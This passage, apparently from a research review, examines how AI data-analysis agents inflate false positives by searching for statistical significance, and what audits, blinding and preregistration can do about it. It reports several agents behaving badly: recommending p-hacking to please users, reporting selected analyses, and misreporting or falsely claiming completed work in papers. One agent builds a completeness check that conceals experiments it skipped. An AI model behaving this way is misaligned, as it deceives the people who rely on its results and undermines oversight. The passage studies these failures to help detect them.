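Better test selection would not fix the problem in the employment data. Every P-Bench task has one question and a 5% threshold, and Miao and colleagues say the benchmark does not assess corrections for multiple comparisons. An agent could get every task right and still report a false effect 98% of the time when it chooses its own question.

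### How often does this happen in ordinary research?

None of these experiments measures how often agents report false effects in ordinary research. Every effect in the null data was zero, but research datasets usually contain some real effects. An agent that looks for the strongest result will often find one of those.

Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated versions of the employment programme that worked. In one version, the programme raised employment at twelve months by 6.2 percentage points, which also affected hours, earnings and training. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in all 99 datasets from this version, but in 12 of them the finding concerned an outcome that the programme did not affect. When the programme raised employment by 9.6 points, GPT-6-Luna made this error in one of 99 datasets.

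The share of false findings depends heavily on how many programmes work. If half of all programmes did nothing and half had the 6.2-point effect, about 56% of GPT-6-Luna's significant findings would be false. If only one programme in ten did nothing, about 21% would be false. No one knows which mixture resembles the data researchers give to agents.

The same results show that a significant finding from such a search is very weak evidence that a programme works. GPT-6-Luna reported one for 98% of the programmes that had no effect and 100% of those that worked. A significant finding was about 1.02 times as likely when a programme worked as when it didn't, compared with 16 times as likely for the single planned test described earlier.

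Ordinary use differs from the experiments in other ways too. Many researchers give an agent a specific question, which leaves less room to search. But they may also reject a dull result and ask for another try, whereas no one read the agents' results while they worked in these experiments. The models also change quickly, and the wording of a request can alter what an agent does.

The best evidence from daily work comes from Meta, whose staff use an agent to help analyse tests of product changes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that the agent recommended p-hacking techniques "in a number of sessions", but does not give that number or the total number of sessions. Almost half of all requests to the agent are only for existing results, which gives it little opportunity to p-hack. Even a full count of the sessions with p-hacking would not show how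 many findings were false, because nobody knows the true effects of the product changes.

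## What pushes an agent to search for significance?

The freedom to vary an analysis determines how many false positives an agent can find, but not whether it searches for them. Four things might push it to search: the wording of the request, a belief stated in its instructions, a trained tendency to please the user, and a loop in which a null result counts as an unfinished task. Experiments show that wording and stated beliefs can matter. The evidence that agents search to please users comes mainly from observing them at work, and the idea that the loop drives the search is largely conjecture.

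### The wording of the request

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prompt wording on the two coding agents. In 640 sessions, the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts used two framings of the research and four levels of pressure. Across both agents and all four studies, that makes 64 combinations, or ten sessions each if they were evenly spread.

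Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Both agents' estimates held steady under ordinary requests, and the agents refused explicit requests for significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. Under some reframing of the request, however, they stopped refusing and searched systematically through specifications. Their estimates then grew most where the study's design left the most choices open.

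The agents and data were the same under every request, so this is experimental evidence that wording affects the search. It does not give a false-positive rate, because the true effects in the four studies may not be exactly zero. It also suggests that refusals are a weak safeguard, since they depend on how a request is worded and the error rate depends on what the agent does with the results.

Prompting an agent to search can even improve its score. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers asked agents to reproduce published results, and one test used prompts designed to make them search for the specification closest to the original. Claude Code's accuracy on individual tasks barely changed, from 93.4% to 94.1%, while Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. A search aimed at a known answer should reach it more often, although the paper calls this pattern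 paradoxical. Nobody knows the answer in the job-training data, so the same kind of search would move the estimate towards whatever the user asked for.

An agent can start searching for significance even when the request doesn't mention it. When Kucharski asked Claude Code only for interesting patterns, it compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result first. This is a single anecdote, but the request resembles the request for a compelling finding that led to many false positives in the simulated employment data.

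Balani and Panda's own experiment tested how the wording of a request affects a language model's interpretation of results when it cannot search further. They gave the model a fixed summary of a study's statistics and asked for a report in one of four ways. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of wording and summary, and with four summaries this came to 480 reports. A language model acting as judge, given the correct interpretation, decided whether each report got the substance wrong.

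| What the summary described | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Asking the model to look for significance rarely produced an inflated finding. Across all the requests, the judge marked only 5 of the 480 reports as more positive than the data allowed. When asked to look for significance, the model got the substance wrong in all 30 reports on the small study, but most of these reports were too negative, treating an inconclusive result as credible evidence of no effect. When asked for harsh criticism, it cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 reports.

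The judge's labels deserve some caution because some of them contradict each other. The judge also had to mark reports in which only the tone had shifted and the conclusion was still correct. It gave that label to all 30 harshly critical reports on the real effect, including the 29 that it had marked as wrong in substance.

Asking for significance seldom led the model to claim an effect when it could not run anything new. This fits Asher and colleagues' finding that inflated estimates came from searching through specifications. It fits less well with the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, in which Claude Code reached supportive verdicts from nearly unchanged estimates.

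### A stated belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief is enough to bias an analysis when nobody asks for a particular result. They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question, they wrote two opposing *personas*, short paragraphs each stating a belief from the literature, and gave each agent one. Every agent also received the instruction "Analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment."

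The agents ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using all its earlier results to decide what to fit next. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. The experiment used 20 agents per persona on each question and produced 160 reports. The results cover the 137 reports that passed an AI review for major errors.

On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were known. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The pro-immigration teams' estimates were, on average, 2.8 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration teams'. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

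The human gap might reflect other differences between the researchers, such as training. The agents differed only in the paragraph they received, so the experiment is better evidence that a belief can cause such a gap. The personas also produced gaps on the other three questions. Similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues replaced Claude Code with Codex (running GPT-5.4), and when they fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. When they randomly broke the link between immigration and attitudes, the gap on that question shrank to 0.8 points.

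Statistical significance differed much more between the two groups of agents than between the two groups of human teams. The *z-statistic* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2. The average gap in z-statistics was 5.7 between the groups of agents and 0.6 between the groups of human teams. A gap of 5.7 is wide enough for one group's average result to be significantly positive and the other's significantly negative.

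The researchers had logged all the models, so they could see where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened from round to round as the agents explored different specifications. It widened again when the agents chose which model to report, because the chosen model agreed with the persona more than the average model from the tenth round did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

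The agents' notes show how an agent's beliefs can affect which analyses it tries. Two agents ran essentially the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The one with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that other differences between countries might explain the pattern, and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. This is a good reason to change a model, but not if the agent looks for such problems only when it dislikes the result.

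Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models, so their experiment shows how a belief affects the direction of a search but cannot show that a belief makes an agent start one. The biased prompt in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues may have had so little effect because their agents wrote a plan before running any analysis, which left them fewer results to choose from. The two experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference just as well.

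### How long do findings about agents last?

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment in a paper dated November 2026, four months after the original. They found the gap again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but not with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

The original result was probably not a fluke, since it recurred with the same model. Codex had shown similar gaps, so the result was not limited to one company either. The change seems to come from the newer models, although the replication cannot show why. Developers may have trained them to resist such prompts, or a persona may influence them less when they analyse data.

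However, GPT-6-Luna still searched for significance when asked for a compelling finding, and it reported a significant effect in 98% of null datasets. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to another, and a company that tested GPT-6-Luna only with personas would have passed it.

Gunsilius and colleagues warn that specific findings about AI agents' behaviour are short-lived because the agents keep changing. Any claim about whether agents follow stated beliefs needs a model name and a date. Older models can also remain in use after researchers have shown that newer ones behave better. The arithmetic of selection stays valid for longer, because it applies to any agent that tries varied analyses and chooses which one to report by its p-value, whatever prompted the search.

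### A trained tendency to please

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Part of it comes from training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate more highly. Balani and Panda cite research from 2024 which found that these ratings sometimes reward agreement over correctness. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) extrapolates from conversations to data analysis, inferring that an agent might follow a researcher's stated expectation instead of the data.

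The best observations come from an agent at Meta, described in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. The model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes every number. The agent can also load any of 97 sets of instructions when a request calls for them, and 17 of these concern statistical validity, more than any other subject. In a number of sessions it still recommended p-hacking, for instance by removing readings from unfavourable days. Computing the numbers in code keeps the agent from inventing them, but it can still choose among correct ones. The paper also notes that an instruction has no effect if the agent never loads it, and that nothing signals the omission.

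Dropping one day of data can change a p-value substantially. Suppose a product test runs for 14 days with equal, independent daily results. Removing the least favourable day raises the estimate by about half a standard error on average, enough to turn a p-value of 0.12 into about 0.05.

Users often pushed agents to search for significance. Some asked whether the treatment group's result was significant in any seven-day period. Such requests take only seconds, and they occasionally succeeded. In a four-week test of a change with no effect, the four separate weeks alone would give an 18.5% chance of at least one significant result, if they are independent. The overlapping seven-day periods raise that chance further.

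Meta's team now audits completed sessions for requests and proposed analyses that search across measures or time windows for significance, exclude data after the fact, or extend an experiment after someone has seen the results. Staff may look anywhere when tracing a fault, but a decision to launch a product should be based on the measures, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment.

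The paper attributes the p-hacking to sycophancy, but the sessions cannot distinguish sycophancy from obedience, because an agent that follows instructions literally will also look for a significant week if a user asks for one. The two explanations predict different behavior when a user reveals a hope without asking for anything. If a city official mentions that the mayor is counting on the job-training scheme, an obedient agent should run the same analysis as before, while a sycophantic one might keep trying. The persona experiment does not settle this, because it assigned the belief to the agent and not to the user.

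*Intelligence Without Integrity* (February 2026) comes closer. It tested fourteen models on problems with known answers and found that cues about the desired outcome shifted their conclusions. The models that were most accurate under neutral requests often shifted the most, so being good at analysis does not ensure that a model will resist pressure. The failed persona replication is a reason not to assume that newer models behave the same way.

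### A loop that treats a null result as unfinished

An agent might also search for significance because of how its loop works, even if nobody states a belief or hope about the result. In software work, disappointing output usually means that the job isn't done, and an agent could treat a p-value of 0.41 the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the main experiments don't isolate it. He et al. and Miao et al. fixed the number of rounds in advance, so their agents had to continue regardless of what they found. The agents analyzing the employment data could stop when they liked, but their prompt asked for a finding.

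Larger research systems are designed to test repeatedly. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe one in *DiscoveryAgent*, where a "director" agent tests a hypothesis by sending a series of queries to other agents, which analyse data or search the literature. Each report informs the next query. When the director has finished with a hypothesis, another agent proposes a new one based on the findings so far. A system like this tends to run many tests on the same data, because each result leads to another query or hypothesis.

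That is reasonable for exploration, and DiscoveryAgent records every step. But the summary that guides its next hypothesis collects relevant findings and removes redundant ones. If null results dropped out of such a summary, an agent could treat its latest test as the first of its kind when the full record contained thirty such tests. This is a conjecture, and Queen and colleagues do not report it.

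They do report a related fault, in which the system, while developing a predictive model, gained access to the test data meant to measure its performance. Auditing agents found the problem, and the team restored an earlier state, tightened the restrictions and reran the work. Nothing in the account suggests that the system intended to cheat, but an agent that can access the data used to judge it may use them to guide its work.

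Models in similar loops behave very differently, so the loop cannot be the only influence on how they search. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a well-known minimum-wage study, asked for the most statistically compelling result, and then reran the agents on resampled versions of the data. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its original analysis when that analysis looked statistically favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. In a separate application on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it is restraining its search is therefore poor evidence that the results did not guide it.

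Researchers could test the loop directly by asking an agent to run one planned analysis of the job-training data, then showing it a p-value of 0.41 in half of the sessions and 0.01 in the other half. If the agent ran further specifications more often after seeing 0.41, with the request and data otherwise the same, the nonsignificant result would be the cause.

### Why a person in the loop may not stop the search

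Having an expert approve each choice may not prevent a search for significance. In Meta's sessions, the people were often the ones looking for it. A careful expert can also add to the search without meaning to. In DiscoveryAgent, a scientist can read the accumulated evidence and then select, edit or replace the next hypothesis. This may well lead to better questions, but the scientist is choosing after seeing results. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that such revisions add human selection to the agent's own.

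A person can also search for significance by running an agent many times. Each analysis in the persona experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 40 on the immigration question would cost about $67. A researcher who ran them all and kept the report they liked best would be p-hacking, even if every agent had done its own analysis properly.

Experts who are trying to be neutral may still defer to the agent. In a 2026 randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Before making the recommendation, participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the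 best honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference had been assigned.

On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of participants' recommendations to roll out or discontinue the policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

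The experts may not have been careless to defer, since an expert loses little by taking the agent's advice when two options are equally defensible. Their deference also did no statistical damage in the trial, because a coin flip with no connection to the p-value decided what the agent advised. Deference becomes dangerous when the agent's advice depends on the results. Four two-way decisions allow 16 different analyses. An agent could run all 16, find the most significant and make an honest-sounding case for each choice behind it. If experts deferred as often as they did in the trial, they would approve most of those choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test that situation, but experts could not tell from the agent's case for any single option that the p-value had determined its advice.

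The participants also gave unreliable accounts of the agent's influence. They recalled most of their decisions correctly, but over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A city official who asked such an expert why the analysis covered only people under 30 might get a sincere and sensible reason and never learn that the agent had suggested it after seeing the p-value.

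## Can a reader tell from the report that a search took place?

The agent's report on the job-training scheme gives the city one result: among participants under 30, the scheme raised employment at six months by 8 percentage points (p = 0.03). A researcher who chose that group and date before the lottery and ran a single test could have written the same sentence, so even an expert reader cannot tell from the report whether a search took place. The researcher's false-positive rate would be 5%, and the agent's would be higher.

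Reports sometimes contain clues that a search took place. An unexplained age limit or a missing result for the whole sample is grounds for suspicion, and some agents disclose how many tests they ran. But an agent can write a sensible justification for almost any choice, so firmer evidence has to come from outside the report, for example from other reports, the data or the agent's records.

### What reviewers can judge

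Miao and colleagues tested expert review on the 160 analyses from their persona experiment, in which agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer (Codex with GPT-5.4) read a summary of each analysis's outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors, which is about what a reader learns from a typical publication. It judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides of any dispute. Another agent had already repaired the faulty calculations it found, so the 86% applies to corrected analyses.

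People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers did not know that an AI agent had produced the analyses. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers gave a pass.

The reviewers followed their instructions, which were to pass anything that "a competent applied researcher could defend" and not to treat a different reasonable choice as a mistake. Peer reviewers usually apply much the same standard, which concerns only the chosen analysis. Whether a result was selected depends on how that analysis compares with the ones the report leaves out. Attempt 4 on the job-training data could pass such a review because its test is sound.

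The reviewers also agreed with each other only modestly. The human reviewers scored 0.30 on AC1, a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, which implies that two of them gave the same verdict on roughly 60% of the analyses. They passed 69% on average, and two reviewers who each passed 69% at random would agree 57% of the time. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses, for an AC1 of 0.52. Whether an analysis counts as sound therefore depends a good deal on who reviews it, but even a stricter reviewer would not see the discarded analyses.

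### Patterns across many p-values

Some methods look for traces of selection in the p-values. *P-curve* examines how the significant p-values from many studies are distributed between 0 and 0.05. They spread evenly over that range if the effects are not real and each study ran one planned test, but most lie close to 0 if the effects are real. A related check looks for an excess of p-values just below 0.05, which can arise when researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result is barely significant.

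Both checks need many results. Four out of five significant p-values below 0.025 would be weak evidence of real effects, because an even spread would put at least four there 19% of the time. It would put at least 15 out of 20 there only about 2% of the time. A single p-value of 0.03 has no distribution to examine, and either an honest test or a long search could plausibly produce it. The city cannot solve this by using all the p-values in one agent's log, because p-curve requires independent results and those p-values come from the same search.

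A large collection of reports can also mislead if agents search thoroughly. GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate in the simulated employment data matched that of an analyst running about 76 independent tests. The table shows the results p-curve would give if such an analyst always reported the smallest p-value.

| Share of significant p-values | No effect, one test | Real effect, one test with 80% power | No effect, smallest of 76 p-values |
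|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20% | 74% | 55% |
| Below 0.025 | 50% | 89% | 87% |
| Between 0.04 and 0.05 | 20% | 3% | 3% |

The last two columns look alike, although every finding in the last one is false. P-values pile up just below 0.05 when people stop as soon as they pass the threshold, often after small changes to one analysis. An agent that can run hundreds of tests can continue until it finds a much lower p-value, so its results need not show this pile-up.

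### Comparing a claim with other possible analyses

A reader who has the data can find out what other reasonable analyses would have shown. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it with a procedure called *Agentic Bootstrap*, which has three steps.

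1. **Sample.** Agents analyse the same data and question many times, and the software logs every specification they try. For the question about immigration and support for welfare, Miao and colleagues used agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas, which together produced over 6,000 specifications.
2. **Screen.** An AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors. This left 4,392.
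3. **Locate.** The reported result takes its place among the results that remain, usually on the scale of the z-statistic. The m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

Doubling the smaller share allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided test.

Suppose agents produced 200 sound analyses of the job-training data, and only four gave a z-statistic at least as high as the reported one. The m-value would be 2 × 4/200, or 0.04. Then suppose a second city tested another scheme and also reported p = 0.03, but 90 of its 200 analyses gave a z-statistic at least as high as the one it reported.

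| Reported result | p-value | Analyses at least as high, out of 200 | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city, under 30s at six months | 0.03 | 4 | 0.04 |
| First city, everyone at twelve months | 0.41 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Second city, everyone at twelve months | 0.03 | 90 | 0.90 |

The p-value compares the reported gap with the gaps that other lotteries would produce under the same analysis, while the m-value compares it with the gaps that other analyses would produce from the same lottery. The first city's significant result is unusual among the analyses of its data, and the second city's is typical. The second city's scheme could still be useless, because all 200 analyses rely on one lottery.

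Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams that had studied the immigration question. If the teams' analyses were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

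Selective reporting is a plausible explanation, but other differences between the two groups could produce the same excess. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents tried too few types. The agents' analyses had also passed a review for major errors, but Miao and colleagues do not describe a similar screen for the human ones. A team that understated its standard errors would get an extreme z-statistic without any search.

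### How far to trust an m-value

The m-value depends on which agents and prompts produced the comparison. In the immigration data, analyses tended to give negative results when they used the number of immigrants living in a country and positive results when they used the rate of new arrivals. A prompt that steered more agents towards new arrivals would shift the whole distribution and change every report's m-value.

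When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with Codex in place of Claude Code, the two versions ranked the human analyses similarly (a correlation of 0.93). Both versions put the m-value on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the analyses. The other 7% is about 63 analyses, about half as many as the roughly 121 that the first version had flagged. The m-value is therefore more stable when used to describe a whole literature than when used to judge one report near the cut-off.

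An extreme analysis may also be the correct one. Suppose the city's file records people as unemployed whenever the survey failed to reach them, and 198 of the 200 agents' analyses count those people as unemployed. An analyst who corrects the error could get a very different estimate, with an m-value of 0.02 or less. The screening step is meant to remove bad analyses, but it relies on the kind of review that gave such inconsistent verdicts.

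The m-value misses many searches too. An agent that draws ten independent analyses from the distribution and reports the highest result will get an m-value below 0.05 only 22% of the time. Detection becomes more likely than not only at 28 draws. If the search covers only small variations, such as different adjustments for past records, the chosen result may look typical even when selection has made it significant.

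Cost is less of an obstacle, because the comparison for the immigration question cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question and data.

### What an agent's records add

An agent's logs and code can show a search directly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help reveal a search in two AI scientist systems, which carry a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. Such projects use training and validation data to develop a method and separate test data to measure the final result, so choosing a method by its test score is like choosing an analysis by its p-value.

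To test whether two AI systems chose experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% of the time after it. It picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory picked the original top candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it.

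Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to find this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. With only the finished paper, the auditor caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Across the four kinds of flaw in the study, adding the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%. The researchers had inserted some of the rarer flaws by hand, and those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

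Even with full records, the auditor missed a third of the cases of selection, and most of the projects it flagged would be false alarms if selection were uncommon. If one project in ten involved selection, about 22% of the flagged projects would be real cases, compared with 12% when the auditor had only the paper.

The systems and the auditor (a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2025. Later work suggests that the form of the records also matters. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three research systems and asked AI auditors to find the incorrect ones. The auditors were more accurate on claims from DiscoveryAgent, which keeps structured records of where each claim came from, than on claims from systems that left a collection of notebooks or a working folder. However, DiscoveryAgent also had its own audit agent, so the records may not explain the whole difference.

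*RIDAR* (2026) describes a monitor that reads everything a research agent did, in order. It is instructed to judge each run by the purpose the agent stated when it began, not by how the agent described the output later. In the job-training example, this would help reveal the change if the agent introduced attempt 4 in the log as a "robustness check" but presented it in the report as the main analysis.

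An agent's records can show whether it reported its experiments honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model output and all the committed code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In another 2026 case study, InnovationEval, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues report in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that the agents' papers mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts show that the agents were aware of it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

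### Defects in 135 AI-written papers

Selective reporting is one of several problems that an audit of an agent's records can reveal, and perhaps not the most common. In *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge (GPT-6-Astra) compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs and found at least one integrity defect in 114 of them. Many had several.

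| Defect | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

The use of held-out data and the misleading comparisons come closest to p-hacking, since both can make a chosen result look better than it is. More often, the paper misreported what was run. A typical paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's verdicts by criterion, they found that papers failed the criteria on selective reporting only 5% of the time, compared with 52% for those on whether the paper matched the code. The figure of 114 papers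 is therefore not a count of p-hacked results.

The 5% figure is also an unreliable estimate of how often agents select results. The agents knew the rules of conduct in advance, and many tasks involved building or testing a method, not looking for a significant effect. The judge could also find selection only if the records showed it, and 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records that were required. These included plans written before the evaluation, logs of individual training runs and records of attempted work, which an auditor would need to discover that the agent had tried other analyses.

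The number of papers that pass the integrity check also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed 6. Which agent wrote the paper matters even more. In the original grading, 11 of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the nine agents had none pass. GPT-6-Astra was grading its own work, but Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the papers from OpenAI's models highest in the sample of 30.

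Checking only whether a paper's numbers appear in the agent's files will miss many defects. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked a sample of numerical claims by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run that the paper presented as an average. An auditor therefore has to establish which run produced each number.

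Auditors also need records that the agent did not write. In one project that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Comparing a log saved automatically by the harness with a plan saved beforehand would show that four experiments were never run.

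Even a complete log covers only the sessions the researcher submits, so someone who runs 40 agents and keeps the most convenient report can submit a single log in which nothing looks wrong. The log also cannot show what the agent would have done with different data, which is why Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on resampled data instead of relying on the agent's own corrections.

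## Which limits can be set before the agent sees the outcomes?

The city can use logs and audits to find out afterward whether the agent searched for a significant result. It can also restrict the search by deciding, before anyone compares the trainees with the other participants, what the agent may change and what it may see.

### Three simple rules

The simplest limit is a written plan. The city might write that it will compare employment at twelve months among all 2,000 participants, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This rules out the invented agent's attempts 2 to 4 and its looser 10% threshold. It leaves open any choice the plan doesn't specify, such as how to treat people the survey failed to reach. The plan must also be enforced. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code often reached a supportive verdict even when its own plan contained a decision rule. The harness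 can run the planned test and issue the verdict so that the agent can't reinterpret the result.

The city can also limit reruns to fixing faults in the code. The harness can detect a crash automatically and treat the result of any script that finishes as final. But serious errors often cause no crash. If a script counts some participants twice, somebody has to permit a correction, and the agent may look for such errors only when the result isn't significant.

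If an agent may run at most k tests, each at level α, its false-positive rate cannot exceed kα, but it can reach that limit. Suppose an agent with two tries tests at the 5% level whether a scheme raised employment and, if that result is not significant, whether it lowered employment. The two one-sided tests cannot both be significant on the same data, so their false-positive rates add up to exactly 10%. At the same level, a cap of four tries allows a rate of up to 20%, and only a cap of one guarantees a rate no higher than 5%.

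Even the limit of kα assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failed try except that it failed. Each failure then leads to the same next test whatever the data look like, so the k tests could have been listed in advance. An agent that sees more of the results can use them to choose its next test. For example, its first script could print the employment gap in forty subgroups, and its second could test the largest gap. The agent has then made only two tries, but the family contains forty tests.

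*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general bound on the error from choosing a test after seeing earlier output. If that output could have taken M different values, it could have led the agent to up to M different tests, and the chance of an error in the next test is at most M times what it would be for a test fixed in advance. A bare "not significant" gives M = 1. An estimate printed to three digits gives an M of about 1,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. A cap on tries therefore works best when the agent sees very little between them. The cap must count tests instead of runs, because one script can loop through hundreds of specifications, and it must carry over to new sessions.

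### Hiding the results during debugging

*Blinding* means hiding the estimates and p-values from the analyst until the analysis is final. For the job-training data, the city could replace the column that records who won a place with a shuffled copy. The agent could then clean the data, fix its code and run the whole script, but every p-value it saw would be based on the shuffled winners. If the scheme affects nobody, each person's employment would have been the same whoever won, so the agent cannot tell from this file whether the real winners happened to have better or worse employment than the losers. Any sound analysis it chooses using the file will therefore keep its 5% error rate when the harness runs it once on the real column.

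This works only if no other column gives the assignment away. A record of attendance at training sessions would reveal most of the winners.

Particle physicists commonly develop an analysis on simulated data and "unblind" the real data only at the end. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues kept that step when they had Claude Code analyse archived collider data for *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026). Other agents reviewed the written output of each phase before the next could begin, and human oversight was concentrated at a single checkpoint before unblinding. The analyses were meant to demonstrate what agents can do, so they don't measure how many false positives the checkpoint prevented.

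Blinding fails easily if it depends on an instruction. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI reviewer recompute a result without knowing the claimed figures. The prompt omitted the figures, but two of the files it listed for the reviewer to consult contained them, so the reviewer's agreement did not independently confirm the original result. In later rounds, the prompt instructed the reviewer to derive the result before reading the report, which does not blind it either.

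The hidden values need to be stored where the agent has no permission to read them. *Jumbled* (2026) is a program for blinding a common kind of Bayesian analysis. The person doing the blinding converts the program's code into machine code, which is much harder to read. The program then returns only one output and discards everything else, so unblinded values cannot leak. The city's harness could similarly return error messages and row counts but no estimates.

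### Preregistration when the data already exist

*Preregistration* means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a version for behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limit on retries and how they will handle refused or malformed answers. They would also name the primary outcome, the test and the decision rule, and label each analysis as *confirmatory* (testing a hypothesis stated beforehand) or *exploratory* (looking for new hypotheses).

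To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways to test whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

Most of the template would suit an agent that analyses data, but preregistration protects against p-hacking only if the researcher cannot run the analysis before registering it. The city already holds its employment records, so an agent could try 300 specifications, register the best one and then follow the registered plan exactly. Repeating the registered analysis would not reveal the earlier search, because it would give the same p-value.

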